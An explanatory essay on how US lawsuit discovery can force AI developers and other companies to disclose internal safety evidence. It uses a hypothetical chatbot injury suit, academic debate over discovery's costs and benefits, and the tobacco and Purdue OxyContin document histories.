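# Lawsuit discovery as a source of information about technology risks

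## How does a lawsuit make a company hand over its internal documents?

Discovery is the stage of an American civil lawsuit, before any trial, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data, answer written questions and testify under oath. A company cannot refuse merely because a document is confidential or embarrassing. Lawyers suing tobacco companies, opioid makers and social media platforms used discovery to obtain the companies' unpublished research and correspondence. People who say that artificial intelligence products harmed them have begun to sue the developers, and discovery could compel those developers to hand over internal safety evidence, including unpublished test results, incident records, risk assessments and discussions of whether a product is safe.

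The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil suits in the federal courts, introduced broad discovery when they took effect on September 16, 1938 (Simard, 2018, *Seeking Proportional Discovery*). Business groups have long disliked it. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (2010), a paper from the Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes a description of the 1938 rules as an "experiment" that nobody has revisited. State courts have their own rules, many of them modelled on the federal ones.

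### From complaint to verdict

Suppose a man in Oakland follows a chatbot's advice to stop taking his heart medicine, has a stroke, and sues the developer, an invented company called Tarn, in federal court in San Francisco. His lawyer starts the case by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened and the legal claims that follow from it. In this case, the lawyer claims that Tarn designed the chatbot defectively and failed to warn of a danger it knew about. The lawyer doesn't have any of Tarn's internal documents yet, so the complaint has to be based on the chat on the man's phone and whatever Tarn has published.

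Tarn then has 21 days to respond, often extended to 51, according to JD Supra's *The Journey to Lawsuit Resolution*. It will probably file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. *Civil Case Processing in the Federal District Courts* (2009), from IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, examined about 7,700 federal cases that closed in 2005–06. Judges took 130 days on average to rule on motions of this kind, with averages ranging from 63 days in the fastest of the eight districts to 176 in the slowest, so two to six months is a reasonable estimate. If the judge dismisses every claim, the suit will usually end before Tarn has handed over anything of interest.

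If the suit goes ahead, JD Supra estimates that discovery takes at least six months in most complex cases, and a lawsuit over how a company tested its software is complex. Disputes over what a party must hand over add to this time. Judges in the IAALS sample took 48 days on average to resolve one, and 116 days in the slowest district.

After discovery, Tarn can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is really in dispute. Kauffman and Cornett (2018), in *Efficiency in Motion*, examined such motions in ten federal districts. The median motion came 29 days after the discovery deadline, and the median ruling came 113 days after the last brief. If the briefs take a month or two, this step takes about six months in total. The median ruling came 95 days before the scheduled trial, so reaching trial takes about three more months.

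The Oakland man might reach a jury two and a half to three years after filing. Civil cases in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, took a median of 29.9 months from filing to trial in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the other circuits. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* gives 36.9 months for the year to September 2025, but only 32 of the district's cases reached trial that year, so a few unusual cases could shift the median. The national median was 33.7 months in U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. The wait varies widely by district, with medians of 18.8 months in eastern Virginia and 73.3 in eastern California. Subtracting the time for the other steps from the San Francisco totals leaves roughly 15 to 22 months for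 discovery in a case that goes to trial.

Few federal civil lawsuits reach trial. The two sides can settle at any time before the verdict, and judges resolve many other cases on motions. Of the 407,379 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, 1,681 reached trial, or 0.4 percent, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. A single Florida district closed 148,428 of those cases, nearly all without a trial, and excluding it raises the share to about 0.6 percent. In 1990 the national share was 4.3 percent, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

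For anyone hoping to learn what a company knew, it matters more that cases end early than that few reach trial. In the San Francisco district, about 82 percent of the cases that closed in the year to September 2025 ended before the pretrial stage, when a judge and the lawyers prepare the case for trial. Half of those cases had lasted less than about eight months. Many must have ended with little or no exchange of documents.

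### What the plaintiff can demand, and what Tarn can refuse

The main tool is the document request. The man's lawyer might ask for every test since January 2025 of how the chatbot answers questions about prescription drugs. Tarn has 30 days to answer in writing. The lawyers then usually negotiate whose files to search and which search terms to use. Tarn's own lawyers, not the man's, run the search and decide which results fit the request.

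Other tools help check whether the search was honest. Written questions, called interrogatories, work well for plain facts, such as who ran the safety tests and where the results are. In a 2009 survey of lawyers by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, interrogatories were among the most common of 12 kinds of discovery. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath, outside court, and a reporter records every word. Federal rules allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours each, unless the judge or the other side agrees to more. If a Tarn engineer mentions a forgotten test during a deposition, the plaintiff can then request its records. A party can also ask to inspect things, such as a damaged machine or source code. A subpoena can get documents from outsiders, such as a contractor that Tarn hired to probe the chatbot for dangerous answers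 and that kept a copy of the results.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules, reproduced in University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, limits discovery to nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense in the suit and proportional to the needs of the case. In the Oakland man's suit, tests of the chatbot's medical advice are relevant, but tests of whether it could help somebody build a weapon almost certainly are not, even if the public would like to see them.

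A judge decides whether a discovery request is proportional by considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Courts have had a duty to curb disproportionate discovery since 1983. The 2015 amendments, printed in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, made this test part of the definition of what a party may obtain. Tarn could cite the test against a request for every employee message containing the word "safety", but it would have a harder time using it to withhold one folder of test reports that only Tarn possesses.

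The side that holds the documents normally pays to find, review and hand them over, though a judge can shift some of the cost. A plaintiff's lawyer in an injury case typically works for a share of any award and advances the plaintiff's expenses. Since Tarn may have millions of messages and the man has one phone, Tarn pays most of the bill, and companies complain that this pushes them to settle weak claims. The evidence on cost is thin, and the two figures that follow are a poor guide to a chatbot case. In the Federal Judicial Center's *National Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, the median plaintiffs' lawyer thought discovery should make up 33 percent of the cost of a case, and the median defense lawyer 40 percent. The Institute for Legal Reform cites a 1995 congressional report that put the actual share at about 80 percent in securities fraud suits.

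If Tarn holds back material it should hand over, the man's lawyer can ask the judge to order its release. Whoever loses that dispute usually pays the other side's legal fees for it. Defying the order can bring much heavier penalties. The judge may treat the disputed fact as proven, bar Tarn's evidence on the point, hold the company in contempt, or enter judgment against it. But the plaintiff's lawyer can't request an order for a document that nobody on his side suspects exists. Depositions and outside subpoenas reduce the risk of missing such a document but don't eliminate it.

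Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. It protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not by itself make the discussion privileged. Tarn must list what it withholds as privileged, with enough description for the other side to challenge the claim. A company loses the privilege for communications that served a crime or fraud.

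Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it also has a separate duty to keep the records likely to matter, and its lawyers usually tell staff to stop deleting them. This duty can begin before anyone files a complaint, for instance when an injured user's lawyer writes to threaten a lawsuit. If Tarn then loses electronic records through carelessness and cannot replace them, the judge can order no more than is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If Tarn destroyed them to keep them from the plaintiff, the judge may tell the jury to assume that they were damaging to the company, or may decide the case against it.

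### Thousands of suits before one judge

A product that hurts one person has often hurt others, and courts then manage the suits together in a coordinated proceeding. In federal multidistrict litigation (MDL), a panel of judges sends similar cases from around the country to one judge for all the steps before trial. California's state courts have their own version, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Coordination concentrates suits in particular districts. Plaintiffs filed 45,713 federal product liability suits in the year to September 2025, 11,215 of them in New Jersey, according to U.S. Courts' *Product Liability Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit*.

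When the lawsuits are coordinated, Tarn produces its documents once for all the plaintiffs, whose lawyers can pool money to read them. Coordination also helps the plaintiffs' argument on proportionality, because a demand that looks excessive for one stroke looks modest for three thousand injuries. The judge may then schedule a bellwether trial, a trial of one representative case to show what the others may be worth.

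The process is slow. In New Jersey, 55 percent of pending civil cases were more than three years old in June 2026, compared with 26 percent nationally. Mass litigation is probably the main reason.

### How far one safety memo can travel

Suppose that six months before the stroke, a researcher at Tarn ran 1,000 test conversations, and in 38 of them the chatbot advised the user to stop taking a prescribed drug. The researcher described this in a two-page memo and recommended delaying the release. Five things have to happen before a journalist or a regulator can read that memo in the public record, and any of them may fail to happen.

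A company can only hand over a document that exists. If the researcher had only reported the result aloud in a meeting, there would be no memo to request, though a deposition might still bring out the conversation if somebody remembered it and the lawyer thought to ask. If Tarn had never run the test, there would be no result to find, because discovery covers the evidence a company already has and does not require it to study its product.

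Tarn also has to preserve the memo. Suppose the researcher posted it in a chat channel that deletes messages after 90 days. If no one at Tarn had reason to expect a lawsuit by then, the deletion was probably lawful. The memo is gone unless a colleague saved a copy.

Then Tarn has to produce the memo. But if it concerns an earlier version of the chatbot, Tarn may persuade the judge that the version is irrelevant. If the researcher wrote it at the request of Tarn's lawyers, to help them advise on liability, Tarn will claim privilege. The parties may also settle before the documents are due.

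Even a produced memo is not public. The plaintiff's law firm keeps it in a database, usually under a protective order, which is a court order limiting who may see produced material and what they may do with it. Federal courts do not routinely collect discovery material. A document reaches the court file when a lawyer attaches it to a motion or offers it at trial, and a lawyer might use only a few hundred of the hundreds of thousands of pages produced. Our memo has a good chance of being used because it bears directly on the claim that Tarn knew of the danger, but an equally worrying memo about a different danger would probably stay in the database.

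In the last step, the memo passes from the court file to the public. The judge may seal the whole memo, keeping it out of the public record, or only the test figures. If the filing stays open, anyone can read it, and if the case reaches trial, the jury will probably see the memo in open court. Documents have also become public through leaks and through archives set up under settlements.

### Why this is mainly an American institution

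The United States relies on private lawsuits for much of the enforcement that other countries give to officials. Congress depends on private plaintiffs to enforce statutes in employment, antitrust and civil rights law, for example. In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) argues that such plaintiffs need something close to an agency's power to demand documents, and that discovery gives it to them. Zambrano acknowledges that some scholars reject private suits as a legitimate form of regulation, but the argument is persuasive as an explanation of why American discovery is so broad.

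In civil-law countries such as Germany and France, the judge has much more control over the gathering of evidence, and each side mostly submits the documents that help its own case. To get a document from the other side, a party must generally identify it, or at least a narrow category it belongs to, and convince the judge that it matters. Lawyers do not take American-style depositions. If the Oakland man sued in Munich, he would have to know roughly what the researcher's memo was before he could ask for it. A 2024 European Union directive on defective products, which covers software, brings these countries somewhat closer to the American system. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, courts must be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown a plausible claim, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate.

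## Why would a lawsuit bring out what a regulator has missed?

A regulator may never investigate a dangerous product because it has too few investigators, has no reason to suspect the product, or is under political pressure to leave the maker alone. A person hurt by the product already suspects it, and a lawyer working for a share of the award has a financial reason to look for proof in the company's own files. Zambrano developed this into a general theory that private parties who use discovery do part of a regulator's work.

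### Discovery as a private subpoena

The theory starts from the statutes that Congress leaves largely to private plaintiffs to enforce. Private parties bring 98 percent of suits under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and they brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust suits between 1975 and 2012. These plaintiffs often have to prove things like a manager's motive or a secret price agreement, for which only the defendant has evidence. Zambrano argues that Congress relied on broad discovery when it left enforcement to them, and cites hearings and debates in which speakers took such discovery for granted. France also has strong laws against discrimination, but comparative research that Zambrano cites finds them badly underenforced because plaintiffs can't get the employer's records.

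An agency can issue an administrative subpoena, which is an order to hand over documents or testify, without a judge's permission. Until 1970, a party in federal court who wanted documents needed permission and had to show good cause. The committee that writes the federal rules then dropped this requirement, around the time Congress was passing major civil rights and environmental laws. An agency can still start earlier, on little more than curiosity, while a plaintiff first needs a complaint that can survive a motion to dismiss.

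A company normally pays the cost of complying with an agency's subpoena, as the side producing documents does in discovery. In a 2015 case that Zambrano describes, McDonald's objected that a labor agency's subpoenas would cost it more than $1 million when it could owe at most $50,000. The court enforced them anyway, because the agency needed to investigate and McDonald's had not shown that it couldn't handle the cost. If the person requesting documents in a private suit had to pay instead, the Oakland man suing Tarn over his stroke could see the company's messages only if he could afford the search.

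Zambrano finally argues that discovery also affects companies that nobody has sued. Managers who know that a hostile lawyer may one day read their files have a reason to obey the law now, and they can also learn from what comes out about other companies. Disney's shareholders, for example, sued over a payment of about $140 million to a departing executive, in a case that went to trial in the 2000s. The case produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts, along with business records and letters. Disney won, and the discovery seems to have been more useful outside the dispute than in settling it. The company rebuilt the way its board worked, other companies followed, and the disclosures informed new federal rules on executive pay.

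Sometimes the company's own lawyers are the first to learn of a problem. A New York lawyer told researchers in the 1980s about defending a product liability suit, discovering that the client's safety and quality controls "were a mess", and telling the chief executive.

These examples show that discovery can change conduct, but not how often it does. Zambrano admits that the expense and bad publicity of a lawsuit may explain some of the reforms, and that in many other cases a company surely pays for discovery and nothing improves.

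The theory also has a gap where AI is concerned. It rests on Congress's decision to rely on private plaintiffs, but the Oakland man is suing mainly under state tort law, the law on injuries and other civil wrongs, which judges developed. Robin Effron, who reviewed the article favorably for Jotwell, asked whether a general theory of discovery can leave out so much litigation. Zambrano answers that discovery in mass injury cases may have the same effects on companies, even though its legitimacy needs a different argument. That seems right, because a developer deciding whether to delay a release will care that a jury might read its test results, no matter which legislature or court created the claim.

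### Why an injured person's lawyer keeps looking

The simplest reason agencies miss things is that they are short of staff. The Department of Labor investigates fewer than 1 percent of the employers covered by federal wage law each year. A worker who complains to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about discrimination usually gets a letter giving permission to sue, which in practice means the government won't sue. Stancil (2018), a critic of the case for broader discovery, points to these letters in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* and accepts that private suits can expose illegal conduct that companies have hidden.

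Even a well-staffed agency needs a reason to pick one company out of thousands, and customers, employees and competitors often notice a problem first. Lawsuits over faulty Firestone tires prompted the federal highway safety agency to act. Airlines may also learn of turbulence injuries through lawsuits when those injuries never appeared in official accident reports. Zambrano also cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study that found hundreds of instances in which government enforcement followed private suits.

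In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that an industry can influence a single agency more easily than many courts in different states. They concede that companies can still lobby legislatures to restrict lawsuits, and that industry groups have long done so. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, also counts distance from interest-group politics among the advantages of lawsuits as a source of safety information. Another advantage is that every suit includes an adversary who gains by finding flaws in the company's account.

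A lawyer who is paid a share of the award has a larger financial stake in finding a single memo than a government investigator on a salary. Suppose the Oakland man's lawyer will take a third of any award, expects an award of $3 million, and has a 40 percent chance of winning. The expected fee is $400,000. If proof that Tarn knew of the danger would raise the chance to 70 percent, finding it would add $300,000 to the expected fee, enough to justify months of searching.

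Lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to turn away weak cases, and because they don't bill by the hour, they earn nothing extra by demanding useless documents. Critics still object that people who sue for profit will bring worthless cases, and Zambrano concedes that some lawyers will file weak suits in the hope that the company will pay to settle. Government enforcers have distorted incentives too, since an agency may chase large fines because they look impressive, or grow too close to the industry it oversees.

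Zambrano also suggests that plaintiffs will limit their discovery requests because the defendant can make burdensome requests in return. This may work between two corporations, but it won't do much to restrain an individual plaintiff whose relevant records are all on one phone, since he has little to produce.

### How the liability rule directs the search

The evidence a lawyer looks for depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. Under negligence, Tarn is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the man's lawyer needs to know which tests Tarn ran, what its staff said about the results, and which precautions it considered and rejected. Under strict liability, Tarn could have to pay even if it had been as careful as possible. The lawyer would still have to show that the chatbot's advice caused the stroke, but Tarn's internal argument about delaying the release might no longer affect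 whether it was liable. A judge could then refuse a request for those messages as irrelevant, and the lawyer would have less reason to make it.

The law on defective products combines negligence and strict liability in ways that vary by state. In many design cases, the plaintiff has to show that a design's risks outweighed its benefits, which usually means hiring an engineer to study it. Although lawyers often describe product liability as strict, such a claim can require nearly as much investigation as a negligence claim.

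Economists have usually preferred strict liability to negligence because it is simpler to apply, and because a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason both to take more care and to do less of a risky activity. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, challenge this view by taking into account the information that lawsuits produce. A negligence case can reveal how a company behaved, and customers who learn that it was reckless may go elsewhere, which leads the company to do less of the risky activity.

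Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this argument to AI developers. If plaintiffs can win without proving fault, they have less incentive to investigate and publicize a developer's safety procedures, internal deliberations and trade-offs between risk and benefit. The public then learns less, and the developer avoids some damage to its reputation. According to several empirical studies, reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Ramakrishnan also cites research which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped to start some car recalls.

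Ramakrishnan thinks the argument is strong but ultimately does not accept it. When a chatbot plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone. He objects on moral grounds to making a person who very probably deserves compensation bear extra expense and uncertainty so that the public can learn more about the company. He also argues that plaintiffs will investigate anyway, because a jury that thinks the company behaved outrageously may award punitive damages on top of compensation. He points to the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

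The Raine complaint is good evidence of what plaintiffs' lawyers want to prove, but weaker evidence of how much they would uncover under a lower burden of proof, since a company that expects to lose may settle before it has produced many documents. Ramakrishnan's moral objection does not depend on how much they would uncover. Anyone who wants to keep the burden of proof high for the sake of disclosure has to explain why injured people should have a harder time winning their cases.

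### What discovery costs and whether it is worth it

Two years before Zambrano, Stancil responded to scholars who wanted to undo the 2015 proportionality amendments because discovery benefits society. He argues that deciding whether society needs more discovery would require defining what the lawsuits are meant to achieve, measuring how far they achieve it, and comparing the result with what else the money could buy. Nobody can do this reliably. When Congress banned racial discrimination in employment, for instance, it did not provide the resources to eliminate every case, and no one knows what level of enforcement it intended. Stancil suspects that commentators rely on their own politics instead, with liberals favoring plaintiffs and conservatives favoring defendants.

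Stancil also disputes the appeal to what Congress wanted. Congress can write special discovery rules when it wants to. In 1995, it required discovery in many securities suits to stop while a motion to dismiss is pending. If Congress passes a statute without such rules, Stancil reasons, it accepts that the general rules may change later. This weakens Zambrano's claim that judges who narrow discovery may be breaking a bargain made in Congress, though legislators may well have counted on broad discovery without writing it into the statute.

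The two sides' figures for the cost of discovery are compatible because they are percentages of different amounts. Stancil puts discovery at 30 to 50 percent of the cost of litigation in many cases. Zambrano reports a survey in which the median defendant's discovery costs came to 3.3 percent of the amount in dispute. For example, if a defendant spends $80,000 fighting a $1 million claim, including $33,000 on discovery, then discovery is 41 percent of the cost of litigation and 3.3 percent of the amount in dispute.

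The studies that Zambrano collects also suggest that more than half of federal civil cases involve little or no discovery, and that fewer than 5 percent have high discovery costs. In those expensive cases, discovery can cost 32 percent or more of the amount in dispute. Much of this evidence comes from surveys of lawyers, and some of it dates from around 1980, long before electronic records greatly increased the amount of material to search. A suit requiring a search of millions of an AI developer's messages would probably be among the expensive ones, so the typical case is a poor guide to what it would cost.

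Discovery has drawbacks besides the bills. Stancil complains that he could not find one article defending broad discovery for its social value that also counted its burden on society. Engineers may spend a week gathering files instead of doing their usual work. Fear of discovery may also lead employees to talk instead of write, or discourage a company from studying a risk.

Zambrano replies by comparing discovery with the agency investigation that might have happened instead. Securities regulators have required banks to produce 750,000 documents in one case involving Wells Fargo and as many as eight million in one involving Goldman Sachs. A private plaintiff's requests can look modest next to these. But the comparison works only if the agency would otherwise have investigated. Private suits are most attractive when the agency would have done nothing, and in that case the whole cost of discovery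 is additional, as is whatever the public learns.

Zambrano does not argue that the present level of enforcement is best, and Stancil guesses that some statutes get too much, others too little, and a few about the right amount by accident. Stancil's objection applies equally to people who are sure that discovery should be narrower.

### What wins money and what matters for safety

Stancil's other main objection is harder to answer. Plaintiffs pursue their own interests, so he sees little reason to expect the discovery they want to match what society needs, except by accident. In the Oakland case, the memo about prescription drugs is worth $300,000 to the lawyer. A report that the same chatbot gives useful help to someone building a weapon might matter far more to the public, but it wouldn't help the man win, so the lawyer has no financial reason to ask for it.

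Some dangers have no plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite election interference, which may do serious damage without causing the physical injury or property loss that tort law deals with. Harm spread thinly over many people is also difficult to sue over, and someone robbed with the help of an AI system may never find out that AI was involved. Near misses don't produce plaintiffs either. If the Oakland man had ignored the chatbot and kept taking his medicine, Tarn's safety testing would have been just as poor, but he would have had no injury to sue over.

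Lawsuits can be useful without uncovering everything, because a regulator can follow up on what they do uncover, as happened with Firestone. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would probably choose regulation over tort law for advanced AI if they had to pick one, but they want lawsuits to fill the gap until regulation exists and to supplement it afterward.

A regulator that read the memo about Tarn's 1,000 test conversations would still want to know how the chatbot handled other medical questions, whether later versions were safer, and how competing products performed on the same test. The man's lawyer can win the case without answering those questions.

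## What did the tobacco and opioid lawsuits reveal, and how?

The cigarette companies kept most of their internal research secret through forty years of lawsuits, until a suit that Minnesota filed in 1994 forced them to hand over about 35 million pages. The first suit came in 1954, soon after published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. According to Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, the companies turned over virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who all represented Minnesota, give a long account of the Minnesota case in *Decades of Deceit*. They are hardly neutral, but they quote the court orders and the companies' own papers at length.

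### Why the early tobacco suits produced so little

Smokers in the early cases had to prove that cigarettes had caused their cancer and that the manufacturer could have foreseen the danger. In a 1960 trial over the cancer of a smoker named Lartigue, the jury found for R.J. Reynolds. The judge was sure afterwards that the jurors had not accepted that smoking caused the disease.

Reynolds had evidence in its files that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1953 one of its scientists, Claude Teague, surveyed the research and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), visited the American companies to find out what people there believed. They reported that everyone they met thought smoking caused lung cancer, except one man who didn't work for a tobacco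 company.

Ciresi and colleagues think that such documents would surely have changed the Lartigue verdict. They would certainly have helped, mainly by showing the jury that people inside the industry accepted what it denied in court. The science itself would have mattered less, since Teague was reviewing other people's work. David Hardy, a lawyer who defended the industry, warned Brown & Williamson in 1970 that proof of a company's actual knowledge would greatly help a smoker win compensation and could also support punitive damages.

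By the 1980s cigarette packs carried warnings, and the companies argued that everybody knew the risks and that smokers had chosen freely. That defense is much weaker if smokers are addicted. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, a trade group, passed on a warning from the industry's main law firm that nobody could defend continued smoking as free choice if the smoker was addicted. Neither document came out during the suits of the 1980s.

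The companies also made the suits ruinously expensive for plaintiffs. They resisted even basic requests until a judge ordered them to comply, and they questioned dozens of minor witnesses across the country. They obtained confidentiality orders that stopped smokers' lawyers from sharing documents with each other, so each new plaintiff had to start again. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company had won by making plaintiffs spend all of their money.

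Two New Jersey cases brought by the same group of law firms got further. In *Cipollone*, a judge compelled the companies to release thousands of pages of confidential documents, and Walburn puts the total from that case and other injury suits of the 1980s at about 1.7 million pages. In *Haines*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud in 1992 to reject the companies' claims of privilege over research that their lawyers had overseen. An appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds. It also removed Sarokin from the case because of his remarks about the industry, including that it might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". The plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years, citing the cost.

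### Minnesota's 35 million pages

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a firm that represented Brown & Williamson, leaked about 4,000 pages from the company and its British affiliates, including the 1963 memo on addiction. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* later devoted an issue to them. Many lawyers concluded that further discovery was unnecessary.

In August 1994, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies to recover what the two had spent on treating smokers. The companies' defense that people freely chose to smoke was harder to use against a state and an insurer, which had made no such choice. The companies also could not exhaust a state's resources as easily as a small law firm's.

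The tobacco companies first offered only what they had already produced in other cases. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and eventually produced more than four million in Minnesota. Philip Morris's total rose from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. The companies' lawyers objected to requests by saying they did not understand terms such as "addictive" and "smoking and health".

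Minnesota learned which documents existed by obtaining the tobacco companies' indexes. Defense lawyers had begun compiling them in the 1980s, and Reynolds alone had spent $90 million on its index. The companies argued that the indexes would expose their lawyers' thinking. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over only the factual entries, such as each document's author, date and title. He estimated that five lawyers working twelve-hour days would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. The dispute lasted sixteen months and went to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear it.

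Some material was abroad. Philip Morris had a research laboratory in Cologne, and a handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, its former research director, begins with an instruction to ship all documents there. The note adds that any important letters that have to be sent should go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when Minnesota's lawyers asked him about the note. Judge Fitzpatrick found that Philip Morris had tried to hide documents among its affiliates. American Tobacco never fully obeyed the court's orders, so he told the jury that it could assume the missing information was unfavorable.

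### How the companies lost their privilege claims

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. One was a 1955 report by a Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies". In its list of withheld documents, Reynolds omitted the title and described the report as work done at the request of the legal department to help lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue".

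Minnesota argued that sending scientific research to a lawyer does not turn it into legal advice. It also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which requires a party to show that a communication helped to further a crime or fraud and was closely related to it. At this stage, the party does not have to prove the fraud, only to present enough evidence to require the other side to respond. Minnesota started with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that the companies ran in newspapers in January 1954. In it, they promised to support research into smoking and health and to cooperate with public health officials. They set up a research body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented as independent.

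But documents that the companies had already produced showed that industry lawyers chose some of the Council's projects. If the scientific director did not like a project, it could become a "lawyers' special project", and the companies then claimed privilege over the results. In 1978 a senior figure at the Council suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". Fitzpatrick ruled in May 1997 that this evidence was enough to invoke the exception. He had been losing patience with the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, and just before the ruling had criticized them for failing to finish their document logs four months after discovery should have ended.

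The judge still had to decide which documents to release. The companies wanted a ruling on each one, which he calculated would take a lawyer more than six years at five minutes per document. Instead, he had a court-appointed lawyer, called a special master, sort them into categories and examine samples from each. In February 1998, several weeks into the trial, the special master recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly a sixth of those the companies had withheld. They were mostly about scientific research and the industry's public statements. The Supreme Court refused to block the release on April 6, and the case settled on May 8, before the jury could decide whether there had been any fraud.

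These documents showed why some of the earlier ones had stayed hidden. According to a memo by Reynolds's outside lawyers, Teague recalled that the company's legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey, and he believed that the general counsel had wanted the copies collected and destroyed. Another Reynolds scientist, who was studying cancer-causing chemicals in smoke in the mid-1960s, was told to record his work in a laboratory notebook and not to write a final report.

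Some documents were less damaging than they first looked. The Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* describes a memo about "invalidating" around 15 Reynolds research reports a year. Some of the stated reasons were ordinary, such as errors in interpreting data, and nothing Minnesota presented that day showed that the companies had removed reports from their files.

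The public first got the 39,000 documents through Congress. A House committee chairman had subpoenaed them, and the companies gave him copies the same day they gave them to Minnesota. The documents were then posted on a congressional website.

### The tobacco archives

Minnesota's settlement was worth an estimated $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years and another $469 million to Blue Cross. It also kept open two document depositories, one in Minneapolis and one for BAT's papers in Guildford, England. Later in 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which had its own disclosure terms, with 46 other states. More than a decade later, the two settlements had led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*, a review of the trial's legacy. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) gives a figure of more than 26 million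 for the 46-state agreement alone.

An archive this large is hard to use without a guide. Minnesota's lawyers copied only 1 or 2 percent of the documents in the Minneapolis depository, the ones they thought might serve as trial exhibits. Other states then used the same selection in their own suits. That selection is now public as *Minnesota Documents* in the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

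The archives have gaps where companies were not sued. Rothmans International had little tobacco manufacturing in the United States, so the states never sued it and no court ordered it to disclose anything, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*. Researchers can read its papers only where copies had gone to companies that had to disclose theirs, such as Philip Morris.

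### The sealed cases against Purdue

In 2001, West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue Pharma over its painkiller OxyContin. The state accused the company of misleading doctors about the drug's risks. Purdue marketed OxyContin as giving twelve hours of relief per dose, which helped justify its high price. The company turned over thousands of pages under a protective order, including marketing plans and notes from sales visits to doctors.

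In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury. He noted in the ruling, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *W. Va. Decision, 2004*, that Purdue could have tested the drug at eight-hour intervals and changed its label, but had not. He sealed the evidence at both sides' request. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, and the records went into a courthouse vault. Reuters found that at least 16 other judges had allowed internal documents to be sealed without explaining why, in suits filed against Purdue between 2001 and 2007.

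Philip Thomas, a Mississippi lawyer who represented a nurse suing Purdue, received more than 250 boxes of the company's records. He wanted to send 21 of the documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge sided with the company. Purdue has since said it gave the agency "all or most" of them anyway.

In 2016, the *Los Angeles Times* published a report based on leaked copies of sealed Purdue documents. The documents, some of which are in the newspaper's *OxyContin Files*, showed that Purdue had known for years that OxyContin often wore off early. In a 1996 letter, a regional manager worried that doctors were prescribing it every eight hours and wanted sales representatives to persuade them to return to every twelve. When doctors complained that the effect did not last, the representatives recommended larger doses,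 which left patients exposed to withdrawal between pills and raised the risk of an overdose.

Stephens then began releasing the West Virginia records to news organizations that asked for them. Records that the health news site STAT obtained from the case showed that the state employees' health plan had tried early on to restrict OxyContin, which officials wanted used only for terminally ill cancer patients. Purdue paid rebates to the company managing the plan's drug benefits to prevent such limits, according to AJMC's *WVa Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic*.

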